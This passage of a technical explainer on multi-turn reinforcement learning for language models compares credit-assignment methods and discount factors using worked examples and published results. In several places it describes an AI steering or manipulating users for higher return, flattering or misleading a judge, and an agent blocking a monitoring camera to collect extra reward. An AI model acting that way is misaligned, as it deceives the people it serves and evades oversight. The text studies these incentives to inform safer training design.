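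If credit stops at one reply, the two replies have the same score and neither has an advantage. If the next turn counts in full, the reply that avoided the cost question has a return of 1.6 and the other has 1.2. The average is 1.4, so the evasive reply has an advantage of +0.2 and the other has −0.2, and training makes the evasive reply more likely.

The protection works even if the judge misses the evasion. The judge would then give both replies 0.7, but the first reply would still get no credit for the gain from the easier question. If replies were also credited for later turns, someone would have to spot the evasion and mark it down.

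The protection would also remain if covariate shift were fixed. If the current model wrote the earlier turns but only the last reply received credit, the model's behaviour would affect which prompts it saw, but the update would not reward it for making them easier. Developers could still bring the incentive back by training several versions and keeping the one with the best ratings over whole conversations, which would select for anything that raised those ratings, including steering.

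A model trained on single replies can still learn to steer the user, even though it gets no reward from later turns. It may have picked up manipulative habits in pretraining, and one-reply training discourages them only if they lower the score of the reply in which they appear. The judge can also reward steering directly, for example by preferring replies that seem likely to keep the user talking.

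One-step credit does not prevent a model from being rewarded for misleading the person who scores its reply. The chatbot's false claim about 8K resolution was rewarded within a single reply because the judge scored it before the television arrived. Flattery can be rewarded in the same way. If someone shows a model a poem and rates the reply more highly when it praises the poem, training will make praise more likely, whether or not the poem is good.

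## The multi-turn objective, with a worked example

In the business-plan example, dodging the cost question earned a higher total score only when the next turn's score was credited to that reply. Writing out the multi-turn objective formally shows where the later score enters. It also separates crediting replies with later scores from a change that usually accompanies it, training on conversations the model produced itself instead of stored transcripts.

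### The conversation as a decision process

A conversation alternates between messages from outside and replies from the model: x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂ and so on. In a chat, x is what the user types. In a tool-using task it is whatever the tool returns, such as a page of search results or an error message. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, define the problem in these terms:

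- The state sₜ is the transcript so far, (x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, …, xₜ).
- The action aₜ is the model's whole reply, which it draws from π(aₜ | sₜ).
- The transition is the next message, xₜ₊₁, which the user or tool supplies with probability P(xₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).
- The reward is rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁), so it can depend on how the user reacts.

Training looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

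averaged over opening messages, the model's replies and the user's responses. If the episode ends after a₁, only r₁ remains, and this is the bandit objective of early RLHF. Nobody can write down P for a human user. Developers can only sample from it, by running the tool or by having a person or a simulator answer the model.

The state has to include the whole transcript because a user's latest message may be "yes, the second one", which can't be understood without the earlier messages. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore uses the full history as the state, so that the next step depends on the past only through the current state (the Markov property). Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, call dialogue "non-Markovian", but only because they use "state" for the user's latest message and treat the history separately.

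The transcript leaves out the user's mood and beliefs, so P averages over all the users who could have typed the same words.

Methods differ in when they give the reward. Gao and colleagues run a reward model once, on the finished conversation. Jiang and colleagues give zero reward until an outcome appears, such as a purchase or a resolved complaint. In *SocialRL* (2026), a model pursues a private goal in conversation with a partner whose own goal is hidden. *SocialRL* scores each completed utterance and gives no reward for the individual tokens within it.

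*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of reward. Its model works with simulated phone apps. One task is to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off two others, "Gym" and "Work". A program checks each of the three requirements after every turn. The turn's reward is half the change in the fraction of checks passed, so each newly passed check adds 0.167. An attempt that passes all three gets a further 1 at the end.

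### Two policy gradients

Present-step training and full-return training both add up one term per reply, and they differ in the weight on that term:

present step: E[ Σₜ (rₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

full return: E[ Σₜ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], where Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here b is a baseline, ideally the average reward from that state in the first line and the average return in the second, so the bracketed term estimates the advantage. Setting γ to 0 turns the second line into the first. Farquhar and colleagues present the corresponding objectives side by side.

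One of the attempts at the alarm task in the paper by Ma and colleagues shows the difference. The model reads the list of alarms, moves the wake-up alarm, switches off "Gym", and then declares the job done with "Work" still on. With γ at 1, the two weights before subtracting the baseline are:

| Turn | Own reward | Return from this turn on |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the list | 0 | 0.333 |
| Moves the wake-up alarm | 0.167 | 0.333 |
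| Switches off "Gym" | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Declares the job done | 0 | 0 |

Reading the list passes no check, so its present-step weight is zero, even though the model needed the list to find the alarms. The full return gives that turn as much credit as moving the alarm, but it would have given a pointless first step the same credit. Only comparison with other attempts can distinguish a useful first step from a pointless one.

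When the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every Gₜ equals that final reward. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this version, giving every reply in an episode the same final score.

The second line differs slightly from the exact gradient of J, which would multiply turn t's term by an extra γᵗ⁻¹ because J discounts everything back to the start of the conversation. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) omits this factor from its version of the full-return formula. At γ = 0, keeping the factor would train only the first reply, whereas omitting it trains every reply on its own score, which is what people usually mean by myopic training.

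### Whose conversations, and how much credit

The states can come from stored transcripts or from the model's own conversations, and credit can cover only the current reply or also include later turns, which makes four combinations.

Early RLHF for chat used stored transcripts and credited the model only for its current reply. Farquhar and colleagues also credit each step separately, but the model's own earlier actions produce the states it trains on. In one of their tasks, the model being trained writes test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them, but the score for the code does not count towards the reward for writing the tests.

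*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) uses the reverse combination, stored transcripts with later credit. It trains a model to answer questions or ask clarifying ones by imitating logged replies, with more weight on those that led to higher rewards. The method of Jiang and colleagues also uses this combination, although its logs come from the latest deployed version of the model and so resemble the conversations it now has.

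REFUEL, from Gao and colleagues, changes both. The model talks to a simulated user, and the score for the finished conversation is used to judge a reply from any turn.

Gao and colleagues also used the same loss function in all four cells, which makes theirs the cleanest comparison. They started from Llama-3-8B and used Llama-3.1-70B to simulate the user in conversations of up to five turns. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's conversations with the starting model's on 500 test prompts. The figures are the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, averaged over the five turns.

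| Source of earlier turns | Credit for the last reply only | Credit for later turns too |
|---|---|---|
| Stored transcripts | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| The model's own conversations | 54.2 | 56.6 |

Either change alone added about 2.7 points, and the two together added 5.1. With 500 prompts, chance can move a single turn's win rate by about 2 points, so no single gap is conclusive. But Gao and colleagues also tried two other loss functions in three of the four cells, and each change helped with both loss functions.

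The averages don't show the difference between early and late turns. The model with neither change won 60.0% of comparisons at the first turn, against 55.2% for REFUEL. By the fifth turn, it won 48.4% and REFUEL won 58.6%. REFUEL traded some quality in its opening reply for better later replies, as one would expect if training now counts how an opening reply affects later turns.

Later credit did not always help. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with users' questions taken in order from existing datasets, so the model's replies could not affect the next question. On one dataset, the model with stored transcripts and later credit won only 34.4% of comparisons, against 70.4% for the one with stored transcripts and last-reply credit. Its reward-model score also fell sharply, so GPT-4's judgement alone does not explain the result. On the other dataset, the two were within a point of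 each other. REFUEL had the highest win rate on both, which suggests that later credit is more dependable when the model trains in its own conversations.

### Three replies and a discount factor

Suppose the owner of a small café asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula that calculates holiday pay for part-time staff. The rules depend on the country and the contracts, and the owner has mentioned neither. The assistant can reply in three ways, and a judge scores each of the two turns separately. The scores are invented.

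The model could guess the rules and answer at once. The formula looks useful and scores 0.7, but the owner then reports that the totals are wrong, and the patched version scores 0.3. The model could instead ask which rules apply, which scores 0.4 because it delivers nothing yet, and then write the right formula for 0.9. Or it could talk the owner out of the request by saying that a café this size doesn't need a formula and that a list of everyone's hours would do, which scores 0.36. The owner then asks for the list, which is easy to make, and that reply scores 0.95.

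| First reply | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Return, γ = 0 | Return, γ = 0.7 | Return, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.7 | 0.3 | **0.70** | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Asks a clarifying question | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.40 | **1.03** | 1.30 |
| Talks the user out of it | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 1.025 | **1.31** |

The return of each reply is its first score plus γ times its second, so the points where the lead changes hands follow from two comparisons. The question overtakes the immediate answer when

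0.4 + 0.9γ > 0.7 + 0.3γ, which means γ > 0.5,

and talking the owner out of the request overtakes the question when

0.36 + 0.95γ > 0.4 + 0.9γ, which means γ > 0.8.

The immediate answer therefore wins below 0.5, the question wins between 0.5 and 0.8, and the third reply, which is steering, wins above 0.8. The 0.95 is a fair score for a good list, but no score in the table reflects that the owner still can't work out anybody's holiday pay.

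The question's lead is tiny in the middle range of γ, so setting γ there is less safe than it looks. The lead peaks at less than 0.014, when γ is about 0.52. The steering reply's lead at γ = 1 is just as small.

If the model starts by picking the three replies equally often, the average return at γ = 1 is about 1.20. The advantages are then −0.20 for the immediate answer, +0.10 for the question and +0.11 for steering, so the first updates make the question and steering more likely. Once the immediate answer is rare, training would need very many samples to separate the other two, because their returns differ by only 0.01. Chance or a slight bias in the judge could determine which one the model ends up with.

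Some methods replace the discount with a hard cut-off, counting rewards in full for a fixed number of turns and ignoring them after that. In a two-turn episode, this leaves only the γ = 0 and γ = 1 columns, and the clarifying question does not win in either column with these scores.

### When no good value of γ exists

The middle range depends on the judge's first-turn score for the steering reply. If a more lenient judge gives it 0.5 because it sounds like sensible advice, it outscores the question in both turns, 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.95 to 0.9, so it beats the question at every γ. If a stricter judge gives it 0.2 because it doesn't do what the owner asked, it would need a γ above 4 to beat the question, and γ cannot exceed 1.

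| First-turn score for steering | Answering at once wins | Asking wins | Steering wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 | never |
| 0.36 | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | above 0.8 |
| 0.5 | below 0.31 | never | above 0.31 |

If steering's first score is x, steering overtakes the question at γ = (0.4 − x) / 0.05. Below x = 0.35, this is more than 1, so steering never overtakes the question. Above x = 0.375, steering overtakes the question at a lower γ than the question overtakes the immediate answer, so asking is not best at any γ. A developer can therefore use γ to choose between asking and steering only if the judge's first score for steering is between 0.35 and 0.375, a band 0.025 wide.

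The second-turn score matters in the same way. If the judge noticed that the owner had gone without the formula and marked the list down from 0.95 to 0.9, steering would score 0.04 below the question at every γ. A judge who looks back at the original request could therefore make the question score higher than steering, which no choice of γ does reliably.

A middle value of γ can also favour the wrong option. In a toy problem from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent chooses between two branches, and the right-hand one gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its return is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1 and peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5. The agent takes this branch only at intermediate values of γ, where discounting shrinks the loss noticeably more than the gain before it. The branch's undiscounted rewards sum to zero, and at γ = 1 the agent takes the other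 branch.

Farquhar and colleagues did find a good middle range of horizons in an experiment called Camera Dropbox. An agent on a small grid has to push one of two blocks into a hole, for a reward of 1. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a block go in. If the agent parks a block in front of the camera first, it can push in both and earn 2. They varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Agents with too short a horizon failed the task, those in a middle range pushed in one block as intended, and those with a long horizon blocked the camera.

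They also added an approval score to each step, based on how useful the step would be to an agent that behaved as intended, and then added noise to make the score less accurate. The noisier the approval, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task well. The range of safe horizons therefore shifted with the quality of the per-step scores, as it does in the café example, but it never vanished, even when the noise was large. This may be partly because the cheat in the grid takes several extra steps and so needs a longer horizon than the honest solution, whereas talking a user out of a request takes one reply, the same as asking a question.

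### Discounting and the length of the conversation

All three replies to the café owner led to two-turn conversations, so γ only affected how much the second turn counted. When the length can vary, γ also affects how long the model continues the conversation. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, and few researchers have tried other values. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is below 1, the longer a success takes, the less it adds to the return of the early turns.

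Liu and colleagues trained a small model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The quickest strategy is to halve the range each time, which takes between five and six guesses. Models trained with a smaller discount factor γ used fewer turns and came closer to that figure.

Discounting hurt performance on the phone-app tasks. With γ at 0.95, the first turn of a ten-turn success receives 0.63 of the final reward, and the first turn of a twenty-turn success receives only 0.38. Ma and colleagues found that models trained this way took fewer turns and lost the most accuracy on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of tasks completed by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning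 with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), which also discounts turn by turn, reports that the choice of γ is crucial.

Scoring each turn can instead favor longer conversations. If every reply earns a positive score and γ is 1, an extra turn always raises the total, even when the user doesn't need it. *ProCredit* and *MICA* address this by rewarding progress. In *MICA*, the model comforts a distressed simulated user, and a judge tracks three of the user's emotional needs as coordinates, where zero means the need has been met. The reward for a reply is the amount by which it reduces the distance to (0, 0, 0). A reply that takes the user from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0) cuts the distance from 5 to 3 and earns 2. At γ = 1, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so extra turns that make no progress don't raise the total.

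Zhang and colleagues also mixed the two gradients, giving each reply an advantage based partly on its own reward and partly on its return, with γ at 0.95, and varying the share of each. A seven-billion-parameter model passed an average of 8.0 of the 30 test conversations when only the immediate reward counted, 8.4 when only the return counted and 9.0 with an equal mix. In a separate comparison on two models, the equal mix again had the highest test score on both, while the return alone beat the immediate reward alone on one model and did worse on the other. The two parts also used different averages as baselines, so the comparisons changed more than the credit horizon.

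As the weight on the return grew, the test conversations lengthened from about 27 turns to about 32. Zhang and colleagues consider this desirable because comforting someone often takes time. But both successful and failed conversations grew longer. The test also stops early if the user's state worsens for five turns in a row, so some of the extra length may come from models that avoided such a decline without helping the user much.

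## How a later reward reaches an earlier reply

The full-return gradient credits each reply for all the reward that came after it, but training usually samples only one continuation of each conversation. If the café owner leaves with a working formula, the reason may be the opening question, the formula itself, or an owner who happened to explain the contracts well. Methods for multi-turn training differ mainly in how they separate these causes and in what they require to do so, which may be a second large model, many extra conversations, or an assumption about the task. Three of the methods below date from 2024 and ran on models that are small by current standards. Their scores are outdated, but later methods still build on their mechanisms.

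### Preferences between whole conversations

RLHF began with comparisons between two replies, but Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, compared two finished conversations. Like Zhang, Knox and Choi, they doubt that a rater who sees only the next reply can tell whether a clarifying question was worth asking. They also give the example of a seller whose opening price looks too high, which may be a mistake or the first step of a sound negotiation.

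In their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), the current model holds two conversations that start from the same point. A preference model, trained beforehand on comparisons, estimates the probability that one is better than the other. At each turn, a critic estimates how likely the conversation is to win, given what has been said so far. Each reply gets a single advantage, which depends on how the result compares with the critic's estimate. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

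The rival conversation always starts from the beginning, even when the reply being judged comes late. If the model opens badly and then recovers skilfully, it will probably still lose to a conversation that opened well. The states after the bad opening therefore have low values, and the loss is attributed to the opening, which isn't possible when comparing replies to the same prompt.

In the test task, Education Dialogue, a language model plays a teacher who must explain a topic such as the periodic table to a simulated student. The student learns best in a particular way, for example through discussion, and the teacher has to find out which. In one sample conversation, the student keeps asking for a discussion, the teacher keeps lecturing, and the student gives up. Shani and colleagues trained teachers of two sizes and compared them in pairs, with Google's Gemini Ultra as the judge. The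 figures are the percentage of comparisons that the first-named method won.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8 | 82.0 |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3 | 95.1 |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2 | 86.1 |

Multi-turn RLHF here means the same training loop with a fixed reward model that scores finished conversations. The MTPO rows use a variant whose rival is a blend of the current model and the starting model.

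The single-turn judge in this table compared two candidate replies by predicting their effect on the rest of the conversation. Shani and colleagues also built a single-turn baseline that needed no such prediction. They continued the conversation from both candidates, compared the endings, and trained on the preferred reply alone. Multi-turn RLHF still won 59% of comparisons against this baseline, with a smaller model as judge. Shani and colleagues suggest that the preferences become outdated because they reflect how the old model would have continued the conversation, and that comparing replies along one path doesn't measure whether the path itself was good.

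Gemini Ultra wrote the training conversations, supplied the preferences and judged the results in the table, so the experiment measures how well each method fits that model's teaching preferences. A separate task, selling a car for the highest price, had an objective score. On that task, MTPO with learned preferences scored 58.6, about the same as reinforcement learning on the price itself (58.4), while multi-turn RLHF scored 53.2.

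### A learned value function over turns

MTPO needs new conversations for every update, and these take a long time to collect when the other party is a person or a slow website. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reuses old conversations by training a critic on single turns taken from them. Each stored turn holds a state, the reply, the reward and the next state. It stays useful after the model has changed because it records how the other party responded to that reply.

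The critic has two parts, which learn from each other:

Q(state, reply) ← reward + γ × V(next state)

V(state) ← average of Q over the replies the current model would write.

The language model then trains as in ordinary RLHF, one reply at a time, except that the score at the end of each reply is Q − V instead of a reward model's output.

In Twenty Questions, one of the test tasks, the model tries to identify a hidden word from a list of 157 by asking yes-or-no questions, and it loses one point for every turn that doesn't name the word. Suppose the critic predicts a further loss of 8 points after "Is it alive?" and 11 after "Is it a walnut?". Including the point lost on the question itself, their Q-values are −9 and −12. If V is −10, their advantages are +1 and −2, and the model can learn from both without finishing either game. As the critic keeps training on stored turns, the result of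 a game changes the value of the last state, then of the state before it, and so on back to the first question.

The critic works on whole replies because errors build up when it passes values from token to token. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a token-level critic's error is larger by a factor of γ√L, where L is the length of a reply. For 64-token replies and a γ of 0.95, the factor is 7.6.

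*ArCHer* trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, on Twenty Questions, a similar game about cities, a text adventure and a simulated web shop. In Twenty Questions, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, while *ArCHer* needed fewer than 1,000. PPO improved steadily only with at least 1,024 fresh games per update, probably because its estimates were noisy. In the web shop, the trained GPT-2 beat GPT-3.5 with an expert-written prompt.

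The drawback is that training now depends on a learned estimate. When Zhou and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset, with no new games to correct the critic, the version with this policy update scored −20, the score for never finding the word. Critics tend to overrate replies unlike any in their data, and the update pushes the model toward the replies with the highest estimates. A more cautious update, which imitated the stored replies and gave more weight to the better ones, scored −14.1, compared with −15.4 for imitating the best games.

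### Regression on the difference in future return

REFUEL, from Gao and colleagues, has no critic. It goes back to one turn of a conversation, tries another reply there, and compares how the two versions end. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw an opening prompt, a conversation length of up to five turns, and one turn within that length, at random.
2. Let the current model talk to a simulated user until the conversation reaches its full length.
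3. Return to the chosen turn, have the model write another reply, and let this second version run to the same length.
4. Score both finished conversations with a reward model.
5. Train the model until the shift in the two replies' relative probability matches the gap between the two scores.

If a and a′ are the two replies and R and R′ the scores of the conversations they led to, step 5 minimises

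[ (1/η) × ( log π_new(a)/π_old(a) − log π_new(a′)/π_old(a′) ) − (R − R′) ]²,

where η sets how far the model may move in one round. Suppose η is 1, the two conversations score 0.8 and 0.3, and the replies started out equally likely. The loss is zero when the odds of the first reply over the second have grown by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, which makes the split 62 to 38.

The formula comes from the same algebra as DPO, with Q in place of the one-reply reward. The hard-to-calculate constant cancels here too, because the two replies share a state. A single finished conversation gives only a noisy sample of Q, since the user might have responded differently. Fitting by least squares pulls the model towards the mean, so the noise averages out over many pairs.

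The two versions of the conversation are identical before the chosen turn, so the earlier turns can't affect the gap between their scores. Every later turn counts fully toward the scores. The training step uses only the two replies at the chosen turn, even though four later turns may have decided which one won.

Gao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B, which they used as the simulated user and which is almost nine times as large as the model they trained. At the first turn, it won 70.4% of comparisons with the starting model, against 55.2% for REFUEL. By the fourth turn, REFUEL led by 57.2% to 53.0%, and at the fifth it still led by about 3 points. Nearly all of REFUEL's gain came from the first of its two rounds of training, and the second added 0.3 points.

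### One-reply training with a long-range reward

REFUEL has to rewind the conversation, which is easy with a simulated user and impossible with a real customer. Researchers at Meta, Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, designed a method for conversations that happen only once. Their setting is a business that answers customers by text message. The model suggests replies, which staff may send, edit or ignore, and the reward is 1 if the customer decides to buy or does something else the business wants, such as sharing contact details. The method repeats four steps:

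1. Put the current model into use and log its conversations.
2. Give each logged suggestion its return, which is the eventual reward shrunk by γ for every turn in between.
3. Train a model to predict that return from the transcript and the suggestion. This is an estimate of Q.
4. Run ordinary one-reply PPO on the logged transcripts, with Q in place of the reward model, and put the improved model into use.

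Suppose a customer is thinking about a new kitchen. In the logs, replies that asked about the customer's plans led to a sale four turns later 30% of the time, and replies that listed materials led to a sale two turns later 20% of the time. With γ at 0.95, Q is about 0.24 for the question and 0.18 for the list. PPO then treats these values as immediate scores. The model reads a transcript and writes one reply, Q scores it, and the episode ends.

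Step 4 on its own is the contextual bandit of early RLHF. It includes no later turns, and software written for single replies can run it unchanged. But credit still reaches across a whole logged conversation, because a sale four turns later raised the score that now reinforces the question. The length of a training episode therefore doesn't show how far credit reaches, which depends on what the scoring model learned to predict.

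Q comes from logged outcomes rather than a judge's forecast, so it rises with anything that led to sales. Farquhar and colleagues' method would therefore rule it out, even though both approaches train on one reply at a time.

Jiang and colleagues prove that improving single replies improves whole conversations. If the new model's replies have at least as high an average Q as the old model's in every state, then the new model's expected return is at least as high from any starting point. This condition is hard to guarantee in every state because the logs cover only the old model's conversations. Q also assumes that the old model will write all the later replies, and it can be wrong about replies that rarely appear in the logs. A second version of the theorem allows for errors in Q, but its guarantee holds only if they are small enough. Jiang and colleagues therefore collect new conversations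 after each round, and suggest varying the tone, length and emoji use of the logged replies to give Q more varied training data.

The 2025 paper contains no experiments, although the system was already being tried on live traffic. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, the renamed version for ICLR 2026, reports that the system worked in test environments modelled on sales conversations, with GRPO as the one-reply algorithm.

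### One score for many turns

The most common approach today, running GRPO on whole trajectories, is simpler than any of these. It gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whichever turn the token belongs to. If a model searches the web well but then misreads the page it found, training makes the good search less likely along with the misreading.

On average this still favors good searches, since they appear more often in successful attempts, but the signal is weak. Suppose an episode has ten turns, each adding an independent and equally variable amount to the final score. Each turn then accounts for a tenth of the variation in that score, so isolating its effect takes roughly ten times as many episodes as it would if the turn had its own score.

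Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, distinguish three ways to assign rewards. A terminal reward scores only the outcome. A delayed reward also scores intermediate steps, such as whether a search ran without errors, but gives the total only at the end. Per-turn rewards give each amount at the turn that earned it. Delayed and per-turn rewards add up to the same total, so in principle they favour the same behaviour, but a delayed reward doesn't show which turn earned what.

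Their variant of GRPO for per-turn rewards samples several alternatives at every turn from the same state and compares them with each other. The advantage of turn k in a K-turn episode is

A_k = (this turn's comparison) + α × (next turn's comparison) + … + α^(K−k) × (comparison of outcomes),

where α works like a discount factor. They tested the three layouts on a task with two turns, in which a model with 7 billion parameters searches Wikipedia and then answers a trivia question.

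| Training | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 15.6% |
| GRPO, terminal reward | 0% |
| GRPO, delayed reward | 33.5% |
| GRPO variant, per-turn rewards | 50.1% |

The run with terminal rewards collapsed, and its model stopped making successful searches. The comparison between delayed and per-turn rewards is more informative because both runs used the same rewards. But the variant rescales each turn's rewards separately, which changes how much the steps count relative to the final answer, so reward placement may not explain the whole gap.

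Sampling G alternatives at every turn also requires G^(K−1) trajectories over K turns. With eight alternatives, two turns need 8 trajectories, but five turns need 4,096. For agents that also talk to a user, *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) instead samples ordinary whole conversations and compares replies at the same turn, such as the third turn of each. The amount of sampling then grows linearly rather than exponentially, but by the third turn the conversations may be in quite different states, so a reply can look bad only because its conversation was harder.

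Wei and colleagues found that PPO with per-turn rewards, which needs no branching, trained stably and gave the most correct answers on their search tasks. PPO needs a critic, and GRPO was popular because it doesn't. In *CAPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for using a critic again in long tasks. Their critic estimates the value of a state once, just before a reply begins, and all tokens in the reply share one advantage.

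A critic can separate the contributions of individual turns even when the only reward comes at the end. Suppose a model searches, follows a link and then answers wrongly, for a final reward of 0. The critic might estimate the model's chance of answering correctly at 0.4 before the search, 0.7 after the search found the right article, and 0.2 after the model followed the wrong link.

| Turn | GRPO | Critic, λ = 0 | Critic, λ = 1 |
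|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | same for all | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Follows the wrong link | same for all | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Answers wrongly | same for all | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The setting λ, which Ahmadian and colleagues varied for single replies, controls how much the advantage relies on the critic. At 0, each turn's advantage is the change in the critic's estimate, so the search gets credit. At 1, it is the actual outcome minus the estimate before that turn, so the search is penalized too, though less than the wrong link. Wang and colleagues used 1, which protects against a bad critic but leaves more noise in the advantage.

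*CAPO* compares its method with others on questions that need several Wikipedia searches, household tasks in a text game, and a simulated web shop. The figures are success rates in percent for a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs.

| Method | What each advantage covers | Wikipedia questions | Household tasks, new rooms | Web shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | One token | 56.8 | 72.4 | 46.0 |
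| GRPO | The whole trajectory | 56.6 | 74.6 | 44.2 |
| GiGPO | One reply, against replies from similar states | 58.1 | 79.1 | 50.0 |
| CAPO | One reply, from a critic | 64.1 | 86.6 | 58.2 |

Some of this gain comes from a second change. PPO limits how far each token's probability may move, whereas *CAPO* applies one limit to the whole reply and adjusts it for length. In the household game, with credit already assigned to whole replies, this change raised the success rate in familiar rooms from 84.3% to 92.9%.

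Another part of the gain comes from applying the discount γ once per reply instead of once per token. In the web shop, advantages for whole replies gave scores of 74.8 with no discounting, 78.1 at a γ of 0.99 and 73.5 at 0.95. Advantages for tokens gave 73.7, 71.9 and 63.0. Replies in the token-level runs were about 60 tokens long, so a discount of 0.95 per token cuts a reward one reply later to under 5% of its value, while 0.95 per reply leaves 95%. Most of the damage done by token-level credit in this test came from accidentally shortening the credit horizon.

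*CAPO* took 190 seconds per training round, against 195 for PPO, but more than half of that time went to the critic, which GRPO does not use. The tasks all involve tools or games, which respond more predictably than people do.

### The return of the bandit

All of these methods try to carry a later reward back to an earlier reply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, argue that some tasks don't require this. Their task is writing a program over several attempts. The model submits a complete program, sees one test that it failed, and tries again. They train each attempt only on its own score, with a credit horizon of zero.

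The argument rests on a property that Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, call one-step recoverability. Whether a program is correct depends only on the problem, not on the attempts that came before, so an ideal programmer could write the correct one next whatever had gone wrong so far. The best achievable future is then the same after a good attempt as after a bad one. Writing V* for the value of that future and R for the score of the current attempt, the advantage under the best policy is

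A* = [R(this attempt) + V*] − [R(best attempt) + V*] = R(this attempt) − R(best attempt).

When a reply doesn't affect the rewards available later, future rewards cancel out of A*, leaving only the current turn's scores. If scores run from 0 to 1, A* lies between −1 and 0, so a mistake loses at most one point. In a task where mistakes do lasting damage, an error in the first of ten turns could lower the total reward by as much as ten points.

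Chen and colleagues define recoverability by that bound, but the bound alone does not justify training on immediate scores. If a whole conversation earns a single reward of 0 or 1, no mistake can lower the reward by more than 1, so the bound holds even when a mistake ruins everything after it. Training on immediate scores is justified if the current reply does not change the value of what comes next.

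The method, Cobalt, starts from stored transcripts. For each problem, a reference model makes 16 series of up to three attempts. Chen and colleagues discard any series without a correct program, because a real model may never recover from failed attempts, even where an ideal programmer could. They cut the remaining series into partial transcripts and use GRPO to train the model to write the next program. The reward is the share of hidden tests that program passes.

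Covariate shift could return because another model wrote the transcripts. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most proportional to T√η, where T is the number of turns and η limits how far the trained model may drift from the reference model. A model that changes a lot during training therefore needs new transcripts.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the share Qwen3-8B solved within its allotted attempts rose from 32.3% to 38.5%, and a second model of the same size went from 22.7% to 31.7%. Both had trained on at most three attempts but kept improving up to the eighth. The ICML 2026 conference version, *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, states that Cobalt outperformed two methods that train over whole episodes. In the longer paper, Cobalt had solved 34.9% of problems by the fourth attempt, against 30.5% and 33.1% for the other two. However, the other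 two methods' figures come from another team with different training data, and Chen and colleagues say the comparison isn't controlled.

The gains also depended on how often the model could recover from its mistakes. Training on immediate scores worked best when the model could sometimes fix them but didn't yet do so reliably. On problems where fewer than a quarter of the reference model's series contained a correct program, training raised the success rate from 2.1% to 7.9%. On problems where between a quarter and a half did, the rate rose from 30.1% to 57.4%.

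Recoverability also fails if the feedback is wrong. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected answers of two tests, so that a correct program would appear to fail. Their trained Qwen3 model then fell from 47.0% correct on the first attempt to 41.4% on the last, because it rewrote correct programs to satisfy the false tests, which an ideal programmer would have ignored. A model trained with such false results improved from 47.7% to 50.5% over the attempts, but did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench.

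In *TL-GRPO* (2026), a model proposes one candidate design per turn and a simulator measures it. Only the best design counts, so each turn can train on its own score. A failed attempt can still be useful if it reveals why the others failed, but its own score gives it no credit for that.

In a conversation with a person, an early reply's main contribution can be information of this kind. If the café owner has never said which country's rules apply, even an ideal model would have to guess at the formula. A clarifying question raises the best score that the next reply can reach, so V* depends on the current reply and no longer cancels. Some mistakes also can't be undone. The owner may give up on the formula or close the chat, and someone who has bought the wrong part for a tap has already spent the money. Unlike the correctness of a program, the right reply to a person often depends on what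 the model has already told them.

The benefit of crediting earlier replies with later rewards probably varies with the kind of conversation. In the comforting task from *MICA*, where a judge scored every turn, training on immediate rewards did almost as well as training on returns. In Education Dialogue, where the teacher must first find out how the student learns, the larger model improved a great deal when credit was assigned across the whole conversation.

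## Training against simulated users

Multi-turn training for chat needs a new user message for every new reply, to show how the reply affects the rest of the conversation. Stored transcripts can't supply that message, because the user in the transcript was responding to a different reply. For example, a café owner might have written "the totals are wrong" after the model guessed a formula. That message wouldn't make sense if the model had asked a clarifying question instead.

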